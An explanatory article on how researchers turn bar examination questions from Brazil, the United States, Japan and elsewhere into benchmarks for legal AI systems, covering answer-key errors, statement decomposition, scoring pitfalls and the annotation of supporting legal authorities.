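# Using national bar examination questions to test AI systems that answer legal questions

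## What bar examinations are and why AI researchers use them

A bar examination is the test a person must pass to get a licence to practise law in a country or state. In Brazil, the United States and Japan, it combines a multiple-choice part with written work. AI researchers have used the multiple-choice part for about ten years, because the examiners have already fixed the right answers and thousands of people have sat the same paper. A researcher can put the questions to a computer system, count how many of its choices match the official answers, and compare the score with the pass mark for human candidates. A fixed set of tasks with known answers that researchers use to compare systems is usually called a benchmark.

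Researchers use bar exams partly because they are convenient. Those who first proposed them as a benchmark also hoped that a machine able to pass one would have learned to reason about law roughly as lawyers do. How plausible this is depends a good deal on what the exams contain.

### Brazil's OAB exam

The Ordem dos Advogados do Brasil (OAB) is the professional body of Brazilian lawyers. Law 8906, the 1994 federal statute governing the profession, makes passing the OAB's exam a condition of entry. States used to run their own versions, but since 2010 candidates nationwide have sat the same paper. The Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV) runs the exam for the OAB. According to its 2020 report, *Exame de Ordem em Números*, 660,298 people passed in the first ten years of the national format, more than half of all the lawyers then entitled to practise. The Supreme Federal Court unanimously upheld the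 requirement in 2011, and one of its justices, Ayres Britto, called the exam a "social safeguard". Its official purpose is therefore only to keep people without adequate minimum training away from clients.

The exam takes place three times a year and has two stages. The first has 80 multiple-choice questions with four options each, and candidates need at least 40 correct answers to pass. (Someone guessing every answer would get 20 right on average, with a standard deviation of just under 4, and so would almost never reach 40.) The newspaper Correio Braziliense (2026) described the same format in June 2026. Candidates who pass the first stage take a written exam, in which they draft a legal document and answer four practical questions.

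The 80 questions cover 17 subjects. FGV lists eight on professional ethics, seven each on civil law, civil procedure and constitutional law, and only two each on subjects such as consumer law, environmental law and the philosophy of law. The ethics questions cover the rights and duties of lawyers and have little to do with moral philosophy. Almost all of their content comes from Law 8906 and two sets of rules that the OAB wrote itself. Any 40 correct answers are enough, so a candidate who knows nothing about tax or business law can still pass.

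After each sitting, the OAB publishes an answer key listing the correct options. The key for the 6 September 2026 exam, OAB's *Gabaritos Preliminares* (2026), has four grids of 80 letters, one for each version of the question booklet, and a table matching question numbers across versions. It contains no explanations of the answers.

### One question and the law behind it

Delfino, Cuconato and colleagues (2017), in *Passing the Brazilian OAB Exam*, translated a question from one of the 2016 papers, the 19th national exam. Slightly condensed and reworded, it runs:

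> Luana, Leonardo and Bruno finished law school in the same class. Luana, aged 35, already held a manager's post at a bank when she graduated. Leonardo, aged 30, is the mayor of Pontal. Bruno, aged 28, serves there as a military policeman. All three now want to go into private practice. Given the rules on incompatibilities and impediments, which option is correct?
>
> A) Luana may practise because she works for a private institution, so no incompatibility or impediment arises.
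>
> B) Bruno, like every other civil servant, may not act against the public body that pays him, but faces no other restriction.
>
> C) All three hold posts incompatible with legal practice, so none of them may practise privately.
>
> D) Leonardo may not act for or against public bodies, state-controlled companies or firms with public concessions, but may take any other case.

The correct option is C because all three graduates hold positions that article 28 of Law 8906 bars them from combining with legal practice, even to represent themselves. Luana falls under item VIII, which covers managers in financial institutions. The mayor falls under item I, which covers heads of the executive branch, because a mayor heads a municipality's executive. Bruno falls under item V, which covers any post connected directly or indirectly with police work.

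The wrong options are plausible. Option A would be a reasonable guess for anyone who had forgotten that item VIII extends to private banks. Options B and D draw on the impediment, a weaker restriction that also exists in Brazilian law and leaves a lawyer free to practise except in certain cases. A candidate who half remembers the rules could easily apply it to a policeman or a mayor.

The examiners have since tested this topic again. The first question in one version of a later booklet, OAB's *40º Exame do Ordem Unificado*, is about Pedro, an experienced accountant with a new law degree who wants to keep working as an accountant while practicing law. According to option A, the two occupations are incompatible. A candidate has to know the whole list in article 28 to judge that option, because an occupation's absence from the list matters as much as its inclusion.

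Researchers call Law 8906 a norm text, meaning the wording of a statute, regulation or professional code, divided into articles. Article 28 is the gold authority for the question about the three graduates. A gold authority is the article or passage of case law that annotators have identified as supporting the correct answer, and researchers use "gold" for anything human annotators have settled as correct. The OAB supplies only the letter C, so a person has to find article 28 and record it before anyone can check a machine's legal basis as well as its answer.

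### The American and Japanese papers

In the United States, the highest court of each jurisdiction controls admission to practice, but most of the exam content comes from one organisation, the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE). It supplies 54 of the 56 jurisdictions (NCBE, *California and Montana to Administer NextGen UBE in 2028*, 2026). Its multiple-choice test, the Multistate Bar Examination (MBE), has 200 four-option questions, according to NCBE's *Preparing for the MBE*. Of these, 175 are scored, 25 from each of seven subjects. The other 25 are unscored trial questions, and candidates cannot tell which they are.

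Two features of the MBE make it awkward for researchers to use. NCBE writes the questions to follow "generally accepted fundamental legal principles", so often there is no single article of a code to use as the gold authority, as there is for the three graduates in Brazil. NCBE also keeps its live papers under copyright and releases only retired questions. Those on its website include papers from 1991 and 1998, with a warning that changes in the law may have made the answer keys out of date. The Bar Examiner (2026), NCBE's magazine, reported that a successor to the MBE, the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination, would begin in July 2026 and that the MBE would run for the last time in February 2028.

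Japan's multiple-choice paper covers only three subjects: constitutional law (50 points), civil law (75) and criminal law (50). A candidate needs at least 40% in each subject as well as a high enough total, so a strong score in criminal law cannot make up for failing constitutional law. The required total, which the Ministry of Justice publishes with the results, rose from 81 points out of 175 in 2025 (法務省, *令和７年司法試験（短答式試験）の結果*, 2025) to 99 in 2026 (法務省, *令和８年司法試験（短答式試験）の結果*, 2026).

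### From licensing test to benchmark

The proposal to test machines on these exams goes back to Fawei, Wyner and Pan (2016), in *Passing a USA National Bar Exam*. They assembled a corpus (a machine-readable collection) of American bar questions, with the official answer key to judge answers against. They wrote that a system that passed would arguably have acquired key aspects of legal reasoning "on a par with a human lawyer".

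Fawei and colleagues made the questions tractable by treating each one as a problem of textual entailment. In the loose sense common in language research, one text entails another if a person who accepted the first would normally conclude that the second is true. The program therefore had to determine whether the text of the question supported each option. They used an existing general-purpose program, the Excitement Open Platform, without adapting it to law. It was good at identifying wrong options but bad at identifying right ones.

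The good half of that result deserves some suspicion. Fawei and colleagues reported it as an F1 score, which combines two rates. Precision, *P*, is the share of the options a program rejects that really are wrong. Recall, *R*, is the share of all the wrong options that it rejects. The formula is

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

If a program rejects every option on questions with four options each, three quarters of its rejections are correct, so *P* = 0.75. It misses no wrong option, so *R* = 1. Its F1 score for wrong options is 1.5 / 1.75, or about 0.86, although it has never picked a right answer. A program can therefore get a high score on wrong options without knowing any law, and the weak score on right options is the one that matters for passing the exam.

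Bar questions are also a poor fit for entailment in this basic form, because they usually contain the facts without the law. The story of Luana, Leonardo and Bruno does not by itself imply that a bank manager may not practise. That conclusion also requires article 28, so a program given only the story is missing a premise.

Delfino and colleagues restored the premise when they took the idea to Brazil the following year. They described an ideal system that would accept a question in ordinary language, along with all the legal documents of a jurisdiction, and return "both a correct answer and its legal foundation". For the question about the three graduates, that would mean option C and article 28. Requiring the legal foundation makes the test much harder to pass by chance. A program that guesses at random will choose C one time in four, but it will seldom also choose the right article from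 the 89 in Law 8906.

They considered such a system well beyond the technology of 2017, so they began with professional ethics, where almost every question can be answered from a few short legal texts. In part of their work, they gave the program the correct answer and had it look only for the article of law that supported it. This is a form of retrieval, which means searching a collection of legal texts for passages relevant to a question.

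Their claim for the exam was close to the American one, but the wording was inconsistent. In the abstract, they wrote that passing would signal a capacity for legal *reasoning* comparable to a human lawyer's, and in the introduction, that it would signal the most important aspects of legal *knowledge*. These are different, because a student could recite article 28 from memory and still fail to notice that a mayor is the head of an executive.

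The examining bodies say they aim to test reasoning. *The Multistate Bar Examination (MBE)*, in The Bar Examiner, states that the MBE's purpose is to assess how far a candidate can apply legal principles and legal reasoning to given facts. The Brazilian exam's academic coordinators write in FGV's report that the exam has moved away from questions that test only memory of statutes and towards the analysis of concrete situations. If the examining bodies have succeeded, a high score should be hard to get by recall alone.

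However, none of the three countries licenses anyone on the multiple-choice paper alone. In Japan, 2,902 people passed that paper in 2025, but only 1,581 passed the whole examination, according to 旺文社 教育情報センター's *2025年 司法試験結果* (2026), a review of the results by an educational publisher. So even among people, close to half of those who passed the multiple-choice paper fell short on the rest. The claim also assumes that a right answer from a program is evidence of the same ability as a right answer from a law graduate.

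Most of the systems that researchers now test on bar exams are language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. This training enables them to write an answer to almost any question. The simplest test is closed-book, with no legal text supplied, so the model relies only on what it learned in training. Brazilian candidates take the first stage of their bar exam under much the same condition, since they may consult legal materials only in the second. A system with retrieval can look up legal texts as it answers, so its score should be read as an open-book result.

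Language models also gave researchers a new reason to use the OAB exam, because its three new papers a year supply questions that may not be in a model's training data. Almeida, Abonizio and colleagues (2024), in *Sabiá-2*, tested a family of Portuguese-language models on this and many other Brazilian exams. They used only multiple-choice questions because grading written answers would bring in the subjectivity and bias of a human or AI judge. They also used only the two latest sittings, from 2023, since a model's training data might include older questions and their answers. Researchers have to repeat this precaution for every model, as the training data of GPT-4 Turbo, one of the rival models in the comparison, ran to December 2023, later than both sittings.

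## Building the question set and its answer key

Examining bodies publish past papers as PDF files, which are easier for people to read than for programs to process. Before testing a system, researchers have to work out from each file where a question begins, which lines are its options and which letter is correct.

### From PDF to data

Delfino and colleagues downloaded the OAB's past papers and answer keys from FGV's website and extracted the text with Apache Tika, a free program. Some files had encoding errors, some words were missing or broken by hyphens, and footnotes and pages of instructions had to be removed. The team went through the text by hand and marked where each question and option started. A program then used the marks to convert the papers to XML, a format that labels each part of a text. The researchers published online the resulting set of 22 exams and 1,820 questions.

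If each of the 22 papers had 80 questions, the total would be only 1,760, so some papers must have been longer. Anyone assembling a similar set should check the total this way and trace any difference back to the papers, since a lost or duplicated question may leave no other sign.

Counting the options in each item will not catch other errors. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) audited Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), a popular benchmark with multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. In the chemistry section, they found questions that ran over several lines in the source, where the extraction had turned part of the question into option A and dropped option D. Such an item still has four options and a key letter, but the letter may now point to the wrong text.

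*Knowing the Form, Not the Function* (Liao, 2026) started with 240 questions from Taiwan's 2022 and 2025 bar exams and discarded two civil-law questions because of extraction defects. That is under 1%, though other defects may have gone unnoticed.

For *JBE-QA*, Cao, Nishino and colleagues (2025) used Japanese bar examination papers from 2015 to 2024. They converted the Ministry of Justice's PDFs to XML, ran scripts to catch common extraction errors, and then reviewed the results by hand, including a check for answers attached to the wrong question. They stored each question's topic, instructions, any long case description and any clarifying remark separately. One such remark is that candidates should ignore damages and enforcement costs when calculating how much money each party with a stake in a property should receive. Without it, the sums could come out differently and the official answer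 would look like a mistake.

### Awkward forms of question

Even a perfect copy of an exam paper contains questions whose form is hard for a program to handle. Delfino and colleagues found several kinds of these questions in the Brazilian exams, many of them similar to those Fawei and colleagues had found in the American ones.

- Negative questions ask for the wrong option, or put the negation in the question itself, as in "The collective security order cannot be filed by...". The law lists who can file, so the right answer is whoever is not on the list. A system that looks for the option with the most support in the law will do its search well and still choose wrongly.
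- Some questions are sentence fragments, and each option is a possible ending. Neither half is true or false by itself. A system that checks claims against the law has to join the halves first.
- Some have no story, only a phrase such as "which of the following alternatives is correct?" All the legal content is in the options, and a search based on the question alone has nothing to look for.
- Some cite the law they are about, while others leave the candidate to recognise it. A citation takes a system with retrieval straight to the right statute, so its score will depend partly on how many questions of this kind the set contains.
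- Some options differ by a single word. In a question about two lawyers, Rodrigo and Bibiana, one option is that only Bibiana is eligible for certain posts and another is that only Rodrigo is. Neither name is likely to appear in any statute, so a program that compares texts by their shared words scores the two options equally and cannot choose. Much the same happens when one option is that a rule compels a man to pay his lawyer's fees and another is that it does not.

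If such questions were rewritten or dropped, the set would no longer be the exam that people sat. Labeling each question by its form takes little work and lets a researcher see later whether a system got the law wrong or misread the word "not".

### Errors in the key

Official keys can change after publication. Examiners sometimes annul a question because the key was wrong or because nobody could have answered it. *LegalScore* (Caparroz, Roitman and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on Brazilian legal exams, including ten sittings of the OAB exam. The researchers counted annulled questions as correct whatever the model had chosen, because human candidates get the same treatment. They left out the 42nd OAB exam, whose official results were not yet out.

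Their rule is the right one for comparing a model with a pass mark, but it distorts any measure of the model's legal knowledge. Suppose the examiners annul two of 80 questions and a model gets 38 of the other 78 right. Its exam score is 40, a pass in Brazil, but its accuracy is 38/78, or 48.7%, because the two free marks are not evidence of legal knowledge. It is sensible to keep annulled questions in the file with a flag, credit them in the exam score and leave them out of accuracy figures. Marking against the original letter is clearly a mistake, because it rewards a model for giving an answer that the examiners have withdrawn.

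Answer keys also go out of date, as NCBE warns about its own retired exam papers. Caparroz and colleagues mostly used exams from the previous five years because Brazilian statutes and case law change often. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their labels do not reflect later changes in the law. Their data include the year of each exam, but their prompt left it out, so the models had no indication that a question was about the law as it stood in 2015.

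Some researchers take their answer keys from commercial books. Liao drew the answers and the statutory provisions behind them from two independent solution manuals, then checked the provisions against the government's online database of laws. Neither manual contradicted any answer kept in the set. Agreement between the manuals is reassuring, although both could contain the same mistake.

The best measurement of how flawed a legal question set can be comes from the MMLU audit, in which Gema and colleagues had experts re-examine 100 questions from each subject. In professional law, 18 of the 100 were flawed: 11 had more than one correct answer, four were unclear, two had the wrong answer in the key and one had unclear options. They estimated an error rate of 6.49% for MMLU as a whole. Because the law sample had only 100 questions, the true rate for that section could plausibly be anywhere from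 about 12% to 27%. It is also unknown how consistently the experts judged the law questions, because the researchers measured agreement between annotators in five other subjects but not in law.

Only a minority of these flaws are wrong letters in the answer key. The law questions assume American law without saying so and do not clearly distinguish between jurisdictions. An option that is wrong in one state may be right in another, which could explain some of the 11 questions with several correct answers.

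Flaws like these limit what even a perfect model can score. If it picks at random between two defensible options in those 11 questions, it loses five or six marks on average. It loses two more on the questions with wrong keys, so it scores about 92 out of 100 even if it answers the five unclear questions correctly. Score differences between models near that level may therefore reflect little difference in legal ability.

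Gema and colleagues found that models did about as well on the flawed law questions as on the sound ones, and suggested that the models might have memorised them. That is possible, but a model that knew the law would also often match the key, because in most of these questions the key is still one of the right answers. Rankings also changed when only sound questions counted. Qwen2 72B, for instance, rose from tenth to second in professional law. But with only 82 sound questions, the standard error on a score of 70% is about five percentage points, so much of the change in rankings could be chance.

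The 18% figure does not transfer directly to official bar papers. Students collected MMLU's questions from free online sources, so the audit counted any errors introduced during collection along with errors in the original questions. A set built from official papers and final answer keys should have fewer errors, but it is hard to say how many fewer. Cao and colleagues, for example, corrected their labels by hand but did not report how many were wrong.

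### Who may see the questions

Copyright also shapes these data sets, especially in the United States. In *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark*, Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2025) built the Bar Exam QA set from 1,195 old MBE questions that NCBE had released and 1,815 practice questions from a 2013 workbook by Barbri, a company that prepares candidates for the exam.

Zheng and colleagues released the two parts on different terms. For the old MBE questions, anyone can download the question text and supporting passages under a non-commercial licence, but only researchers who request access and accept a restrictive licence can get the options and answers. Zheng and colleagues believe that publishing everything would count as fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. They argue that the purpose is educational, that the old papers are no longer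 on sale, and that much of the material already circulates. They restricted access anyway "in the interest of responsible practice".

The access gate can hardly keep the answers secret, because some of the same questions are in a training file that comes with MMLU, under a licence that lets anyone reuse them. It does reduce the legal risk of distributing a complete exam. Researchers who only want to test retrieval lose little, because they need the question and the passage but not the four answer options.

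The researchers kept the Barbri questions private because of copyright concerns. No earlier data set seems to have included the questions, so they are less likely to be in a model's training data, but nobody outside the team can rerun the test or check the key for mistakes. Liao had a similar but smaller copyright problem and withheld the text of the commercial manuals. The Brazilian and Japanese teams used exam papers from official websites and put their sets online.

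### Whole questions or separate statements

The biggest choice in building a question set is whether to keep the exam's format. This choice matters most in Japan, where a typical question presents several statements on one topic and asks which are true. Cao and colleagues translate a constitutional law question with three statements and eight options, one for each possible combination of true and false. All three statements are false, so the answer is option 8.

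The JBE-QA data set turns that question into three separate true-or-false items. This method, called statement decomposition, shows which statement a model got wrong, which a wrong option number can't do. It also yields far more data, with 3,464 items from ten years of papers, compared with 77 questions in a single year's paper.

The split also changes the exam's mix of subjects. Cao and colleagues had to leave out 52 questions that they could not turn into true-or-false items, and 46 of those were about criminal law. Civil law makes up 57.7% of the JBE-QA items but only 43% of the exam's points (75 of 175). An average over all the items therefore gives civil law much more weight than the exam does.

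Cao and colleagues ran 26 models on JBE-QA closed-book. Claude Opus 4.1 got the best result, an F1 score of 0.861, with step-by-step reasoning and four solved examples in its prompt. The best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) reached 0.731. Almost every model did better on the constitution than on at least one of the other two subjects.

These scores are less impressive than they look. The researchers give 0.488 as the F1 expected from random guessing, but, as with the American questions, a program that gives the same verdict every time can get a misleadingly high F1. Since 47.6% of the items are true, always answering "true" would score about 0.645. Without solved examples, Gemma 3 27B scored 0.652 and GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.632, so their scores don't prove legal knowledge.

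The marking rule made one model appear to know far less Japanese law than it did. The prompt asked for a bare 1 or 0, and any other output counted as "false". Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning turned off, kept adding explanations. It gave a bare digit only 2.7% of the time and scored 0.055. With four examples to copy, the same model scored 0.751.

Even a single true/false item can require two legal steps, as in one item that every model got wrong. A man who lives alone in his own insured house burns it down for the insurance money and endangers the public. The item states that he is guilty of arson of an uninhabited building belonging to another person, and the correct answer is "true". Precedent treats a building as uninhabited if nobody except the offender lives there, and Article 115 of the Penal Code treats an insured building as someone else's even when the owner sets the fire. The best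 model treated the house as inhabited and as the man's own, which is the ordinary meaning of the words.

Practice on separate statements like JBE-QA's may not prepare a model for the real exam. *Self-Verification is All You Need To Pass The Japanese Bar Examination* (Shin, January 2026) compares two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that were fine-tuned, meaning given further training on examples of one task. One was trained on JBE-QA's statements and the other on whole questions in the exam's own format. Both then took the 2024 exam, with its original questions and official scoring. Shin also tried a second step, in which the model compared its answer with the question and changed it only if it was clearly wrong. Each score is out of 175 points and averaged over three runs.

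| Version of GPT-4.1 | First answer | After checking itself |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning, five examples in the prompt | 68.3 | 76.3 |
| Fine-tuned on JBE-QA | 64.0 | 80.7 |
| Fine-tuned on whole questions | 92.3 | 94.7 |

The version trained on JBE-QA did slightly worse than the model with no fine-tuning. Yet it had more material to learn from, since Shin lists 2,770 items for JBE-QA and 460 for the whole-question set. Shin concludes that training on isolated statements does not teach a model to judge several of them together.

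Part of the gap probably comes from the format of the answers rather than knowledge of the law. For example, one question had three statements and called for the three-digit answer 211, but the JBE-QA version gave four digits, 1112. When the models checked their own answers, the difference between the two fine-tuned versions fell by about half, from 28.3 points to 14.0. Most of the JBE-QA version's improvement came in constitutional law, where its score rose from 8 to 21 out of 50. Rechecking an answer adds no legal knowledge, so the model must already have had much of what it needed.

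The January experiment was about training and left open whether a model might do better by judging each statement alone at exam time and combining the verdicts. In October, *XLaw-JP-27B* (Shin, 2026) tested this with a smaller open-weight model that could look up statutes and case summaries. The model searched separately for each statement and judged it five times, and a program combined the verdicts into an answer. This method scored 116 on the 2026 paper and 120 on the 2024 paper. The model scored 130 and 129 when it answered each whole question four times and the most common answer was used.

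Shin suggests that the model uses connections between statements, which are missing when it receives them one at a time. The effect has the same direction in both years, but its size is uncertain because the same system's score on one paper can vary randomly by 10 to 16 points between runs, and the differences here are 14 and 9 points.

Some simple arithmetic shows why the format matters so much. Suppose a model judges any single statement correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent. The chance that it gets all five statements in a question right is

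0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59.

A model that scores 90% on a test like JBE-QA would therefore get only 59% of such questions completely right if its errors were independent, which is a strong assumption. The figure would be 90% if the errors always came together, because the model had misunderstood the whole topic, and 50% if no question contained more than one error.

This applies when the candidate must mark every statement, or when the options include every possible combination. Many Japanese questions list only a few combinations, which helps the model. For example, a question might ask which two of five statements, A to E, are false, and offer the options AB, BC, CD, DE and EA, where AB is correct. The model picks the option that best fits its verdicts on the statements and guesses if there is a tie.

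It still gets all five verdicts right 59% of the time. It makes exactly one error 33% of the time (5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴), but one error no longer has to cost it the question:

- If it wrongly marks D as false, it has A, B and D. Only AB fits completely, because neither AD nor BD is an option, so it still answers correctly.
- If it wrongly marks C as false, AB and BC fit equally well and it has an even chance. The same is true of E, with AB and EA.
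- If it misses A, it has only B, which appears in AB and BC. Again it has an even chance, and the same goes for missing B.

On average, the model gets the right answer in three of these five cases, which adds about 20 percentage points. Lucky guesses after two or more errors add another 1.6 points. This brings the total to about 80%, even though the model is no better at judging statements than before.

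Shin's October results show a difference in the same direction. Over the 2024 and 2026 papers, the system earned 86% of the points on questions that asked for a pair and 33% on those with a table of true/false combinations. A model that got each statement right 80% of the time would also score 33% on five statements, but only about 62% on the pair format in the example. The pair questions may be easier, or the model may gain from reading the statements together.

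The format makes less difference to the strongest models, which already score close to full marks. In the same tests, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 173 out of 175 on the 2024 paper and 171 on the 2026 paper. Storing whole questions is still useful because researchers can split them into statements when needed. JBE-QA has no field for the original answer options, so anyone who wants to use it to calculate an exam score has to get them from the Ministry's PDFs.

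## Assembling the law that supports each answer

If researchers grade only with an answer key, a system that chooses C in the question about the three graduates gets the same mark whether it found article 28, applied a nonexistent rule that nobody with another job may practise law, or guessed. To tell these cases apart, researchers need a corpus of legal norms for the system to search and cite, and a gold authority for each question to check the result against.

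Without gold authorities, it is also hard to work out why a system fails. Shin tested XLaw-JP-27B, the open-weight Japanese model that can look up statutes, on the patent attorney exam. It answered 12 of the 40 questions on patents and utility models correctly, compared with about eight expected from guessing among the five options. Shin suspects that the search found the right statute more often than the right provision, but had no gold articles to check this.

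### Turning laws into data

Delfino and colleagues needed three legal texts for their work on legal ethics: Law 8906, with 89 articles; the OAB's General Regulation, with 169; and its Ethics Code, with 66. They started from web pages and PDFs, which preserve the look of a page but don't reliably mark the structure of a law. In Brazil, an article can contain numbered paragraphs and a list of items, and an item often makes no sense alone. For example, item VIII of article 28, which bars Luana from practicing law, only describes people who manage financial institutions. The prohibition is in the article's opening words, so a program that split the text at every line break would separate it from the item.

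To keep the structure of the three texts, the team converted them to the XML format of LexML Brasil, a project for publishing Brazilian law in machine-readable form. The project's conversion program, still in beta at the time, takes a Word file and labels each section, article and paragraph. All three documents needed small changes before conversion. Afterward, a program could retrieve a single article, such as article 28 of Law 8906, with all its items. A gold authority then consists of little more than an identifier for the norm and an article number.

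LexML began as a joint effort by civil-law countries, whose law rests mainly on written codes, to create a single format for all their legislation, but they gave up on the idea. Only Brazil developed its own LexML format, and the other participants moved to Akoma Ntoso, an international XML vocabulary for legal documents, and EUR-Lex. A question set for a second country will therefore probably need a second converter, though any format will do if it gives every article a stable address.

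The three Brazilian texts have 324 articles in total, enough for one subject out of 17. Shin's Japanese corpus is much larger, with the current text of 8,141 laws (392,422 articles) from the government's law portal and 30,884 summaries of court decisions. For each question, the system searches only the laws that belong to the question's subject. The corpus still contains no treaties, which account for a sixth of the patent attorney exam.

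Most American bar questions are not based on a code, so Zheng and colleagues had no articles to use as units. They cut American court decisions from 2019 to 2021 into paragraphs, then added entries from Wex, a legal encyclopedia run by Cornell Law School, a selection of primary sources, and the gold passages. The corpus has 856,835 passages, which average 131 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or roughly 100 words. Because the gold passages are included, the corpus contains the answer to every question, whereas a lawyer searching a real database can't be sure the answer is there.

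A larger corpus makes the test harder even when the questions and gold passages stay the same. *Bar Exam QA (MTEB format)* (Butler, Butler and Malec, 2025) repackages a test portion of the American data for comparing search programs. Its corpus contains only the roughly one hundred gold passages for those questions. A program that returned ten passages at random would find the right one about one time in ten, compared with about one time in 86,000 in the full corpus. Scores on the two versions can therefore hardly be compared, although both are called Bar Exam QA.

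### Three ways to find the gold authority

In Brazil, Delfino and colleagues sampled 30 of their 210 ethics questions, from eleven sittings of the exam, and one team member working alone looked for the articles that justified each answer. Fifteen answers rested on a single article of Law 8906 and three on two of its articles. Eight rested on the Ethics Code and three on the General Regulation. The last answer depended on how the Superior Court of Justice had interpreted an article of Law 8906.

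Elsewhere in the same paper, the researchers write that almost all ethics questions are based on Law 8906 and that the other two norms account for a minor part. Their sample doesn't really support this, since 11 of the 30 answers come from rules that the OAB wrote. With so few questions, the true share of such answers could be from about 20% to 55%, but even at 20%, a corpus with only the statute would leave one ethics question in five without support.

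For the old MBE questions, Zheng and colleagues had a law student imitate ordinary legal research. The student could see the question, its area of law, the options and the correct answer, and then worked in three steps:

1. Find the relevant rule in study guides, practice guides and the explanations in the Barbri workbook, and list search terms.
2. Write a search for Westlaw, a commercial database of American law, by hand and without AI. One such search was `"due process" /p "termination"`, which finds cases with both phrases in the same paragraph. The student then read case descriptions and headnotes (short summaries of the points of law) until one matched the rule.
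3. Copy a short, general statement of the rule from the text of that case. This is the gold passage.

The other 1,815 questions needed no such research, because the Barbri workbook explains its answers and the team used the explanations as gold passages. This saved work, but an explanation differs from a legal source. In one example in the paper, a private school that receives state money fires a teacher, who sues for violation of constitutional rights. The gold passage, which reads like an answer-key explanation, begins with the rule that the Due Process Clause does not reach purely private conduct. It then explains that this school is private and that its state licence and funding don't change that. In the correct option, the teacher loses for this reason. The passage therefore gives a model most of the reasoning it needs, unlike article 28, which contains nothing about Luana.

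The Taiwanese provisions came from the two solution manuals. Liao looked each one up in the official database and confirmed that it dealt with the legal issue in the question and was the provision most directly applicable to the correct option.

A provision can exist and concern the right topic without supporting the answer. Question 1 of Brazil's 18th national bar exam is about a client who dismisses his lawyer and refuses to pay the agreed fees. *Prova Comentada XVIII Exame de Ordem* (Torques, 2016), a commentary for exam candidates, gives the correct answer, A, but supports it by quoting article 24 of Law 8906 and article 35 of the Ethics Code, which are about fee contracts and the fees that a losing party pays. Neither article mentions dismissal, which article 14 of the Ethics Code covers in almost exactly the words of option A. A researcher who relied on this commentary alone and checked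 only that the quoted articles exist and are about fees would have stored the wrong authority.

| Gold set | Questions covered | Work involved | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delfino and colleagues | 30 | One author, by hand | None reported |
| Zheng and colleagues, old MBE papers | 1,195 | Legal research by a student | Team reviewed a subset |
| Zheng and colleagues, Barbri questions | 1,815 | Extraction from the workbook | Team reviewed a subset |
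| Liao | 238 | Two manuals and a database | Neither manual contradicted a retained provision |

The American annotation took six months according to the paper's main text and nine according to its appendix, a rate of 130 to 200 of the old MBE questions a month. None of the three teams had two people label the same questions independently, so it is unknown how often a second lawyer would have chosen a different authority. Liao's method looks like the best value where the law is in codes and good manuals exist, and having a second lawyer check a sample of the labels would improve it.

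Shin avoided the need for human labels by collecting the articles of law that appeared in fully correct answers, and called the result a "silver" set. Such a set costs almost nothing to build and is good enough for a rough comparison of two search methods. But models often cite the wrong provision alongside a right answer, as Liao found in Taiwan. A silver set also has no entry for questions that no model has answered correctly, which are the ones where a researcher would most like to know whether the search or the reasoning failed.

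### Several authorities for one answer

Three of the 30 Brazilian questions have two gold articles. Listing two articles can mean that the answer needs both or that either is enough. This affects marking, because a system that finds only one has found all the law it needs if either is enough, but only half if the answer needs both.

A companion set that Zheng and colleagues built from American housing statutes shows how much this can matter. Some of its questions have up to ten gold passages. The same results from a standard keyword search counted as successes on 40.8% of questions if the first ten results had to include one gold passage, and on 18.3% if they had to include all of them. A better record would group the articles to distinguish "article 5 together with article 7" from "article 5 or article 7".

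American law makes this problem worse because much of it is common law, which courts develop through their decisions. Hundreds of judges may have stated the same rule in their own words, but the annotator picks only one of these statements. A search that returns an equally good paragraph from another case counts as a miss, so the measured success rate understates how often the system found usable law. Zheng and colleagues recognize this and suggest also checking whether the retrieved passages improve the final answers. That helps, although answers could improve for other reasons.

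The problem is smaller in a code, though still present, because each rule has one official wording in one place. Liao acknowledges that strict matching may reject a legally relevant provision other than the gold one, and suggests that common-law questions may need a set of acceptable authorities or expert annotation.

Codified legal systems also have questions that the code alone does not settle. The Japanese arson item that every model got wrong depends on a precedent as well as an article of the Penal Code, so an AI system given only the article lacks part of the relevant law. The Brazilian gold table has fields for a norm and its articles but none for a court decision, so for the question that depends on a Superior Court of Justice decision, it can list only the article that the court interpreted.

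This gap could lower scores in constitutional law. Shin's system earned 49% of the constitutional points over two bar papers and 87% of the civil-law points. Shin attributes the difference to constitutional questions relying on reasoning from case law, which a mostly statutory corpus supports poorly. This explanation is reasonable, but it can't be confirmed without gold authorities for those questions.

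### Law that changes after the exam

A gold authority that is right on the day of the exam can be wrong a year later. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) presents a Thai benchmark designed around this problem. Its 1,670 items come from court decisions, but AI judges mark the answers from 0 to 10 on the rubric that Thai bar examiners use. For each section of a statute that a court relied on, the data include the text in force on the day of the decision and the current text. The corpus has 394,943 dated versions of 106,041 sections, an average of nearly four per section. When a model searches the corpus, the software can exclude versions that were not in force on the date of the case.

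In one of the cases, a woman with social insurance died without a husband, children, parents or named beneficiary, and her sister claimed the lump sum from the pension fund. The court refused in 2014 because siblings were not among the relatives the section listed as able to inherit. The legislature added siblings in 2015. A model given the text in force at the time reached the court's answer, but the same model given the current text awarded the money to the sister, even though it had the right section number both times.

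To measure the effect, the researchers gave 13 open-weight models the correct sections in both versions. The current text lowered the average score by 0.25 points where the legislature had amended a section and by 0.79 where it had repealed one, since the model then had no provision to apply. Where the law had not changed, the difference was 0.01. Amendments that altered the rule at issue lowered the average by 0.45 points, while those that changed only the wording did not lower it. The score for citing the right sections barely changed even when the rule had, so a benchmark that checks only section numbers will not detect this kind of error.

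These losses are modest on a ten-point scale. For a multiple-choice exam, the rate at which the models reached the same verdict as the court is more useful. With the current text, this rate fell from 59.2% to 57.6% on amended sections and from 58.4% to 53.9% on repealed ones. Outdated law may therefore lower a bar-exam score by only a few points on the affected questions, though that is enough to matter near a pass mark.

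The length of an amendment is a poor guide to its importance. Thailand's Bankruptcy Act used to protect certain buyers from "the two preceding sections", and an amendment replaced that phrase with "Section 115". Those buyers lost their protection from section 114, which reversed the answer to one of the questions. Software can flag that a text has changed, but a person still has to read it to see whether the change affects an answer.

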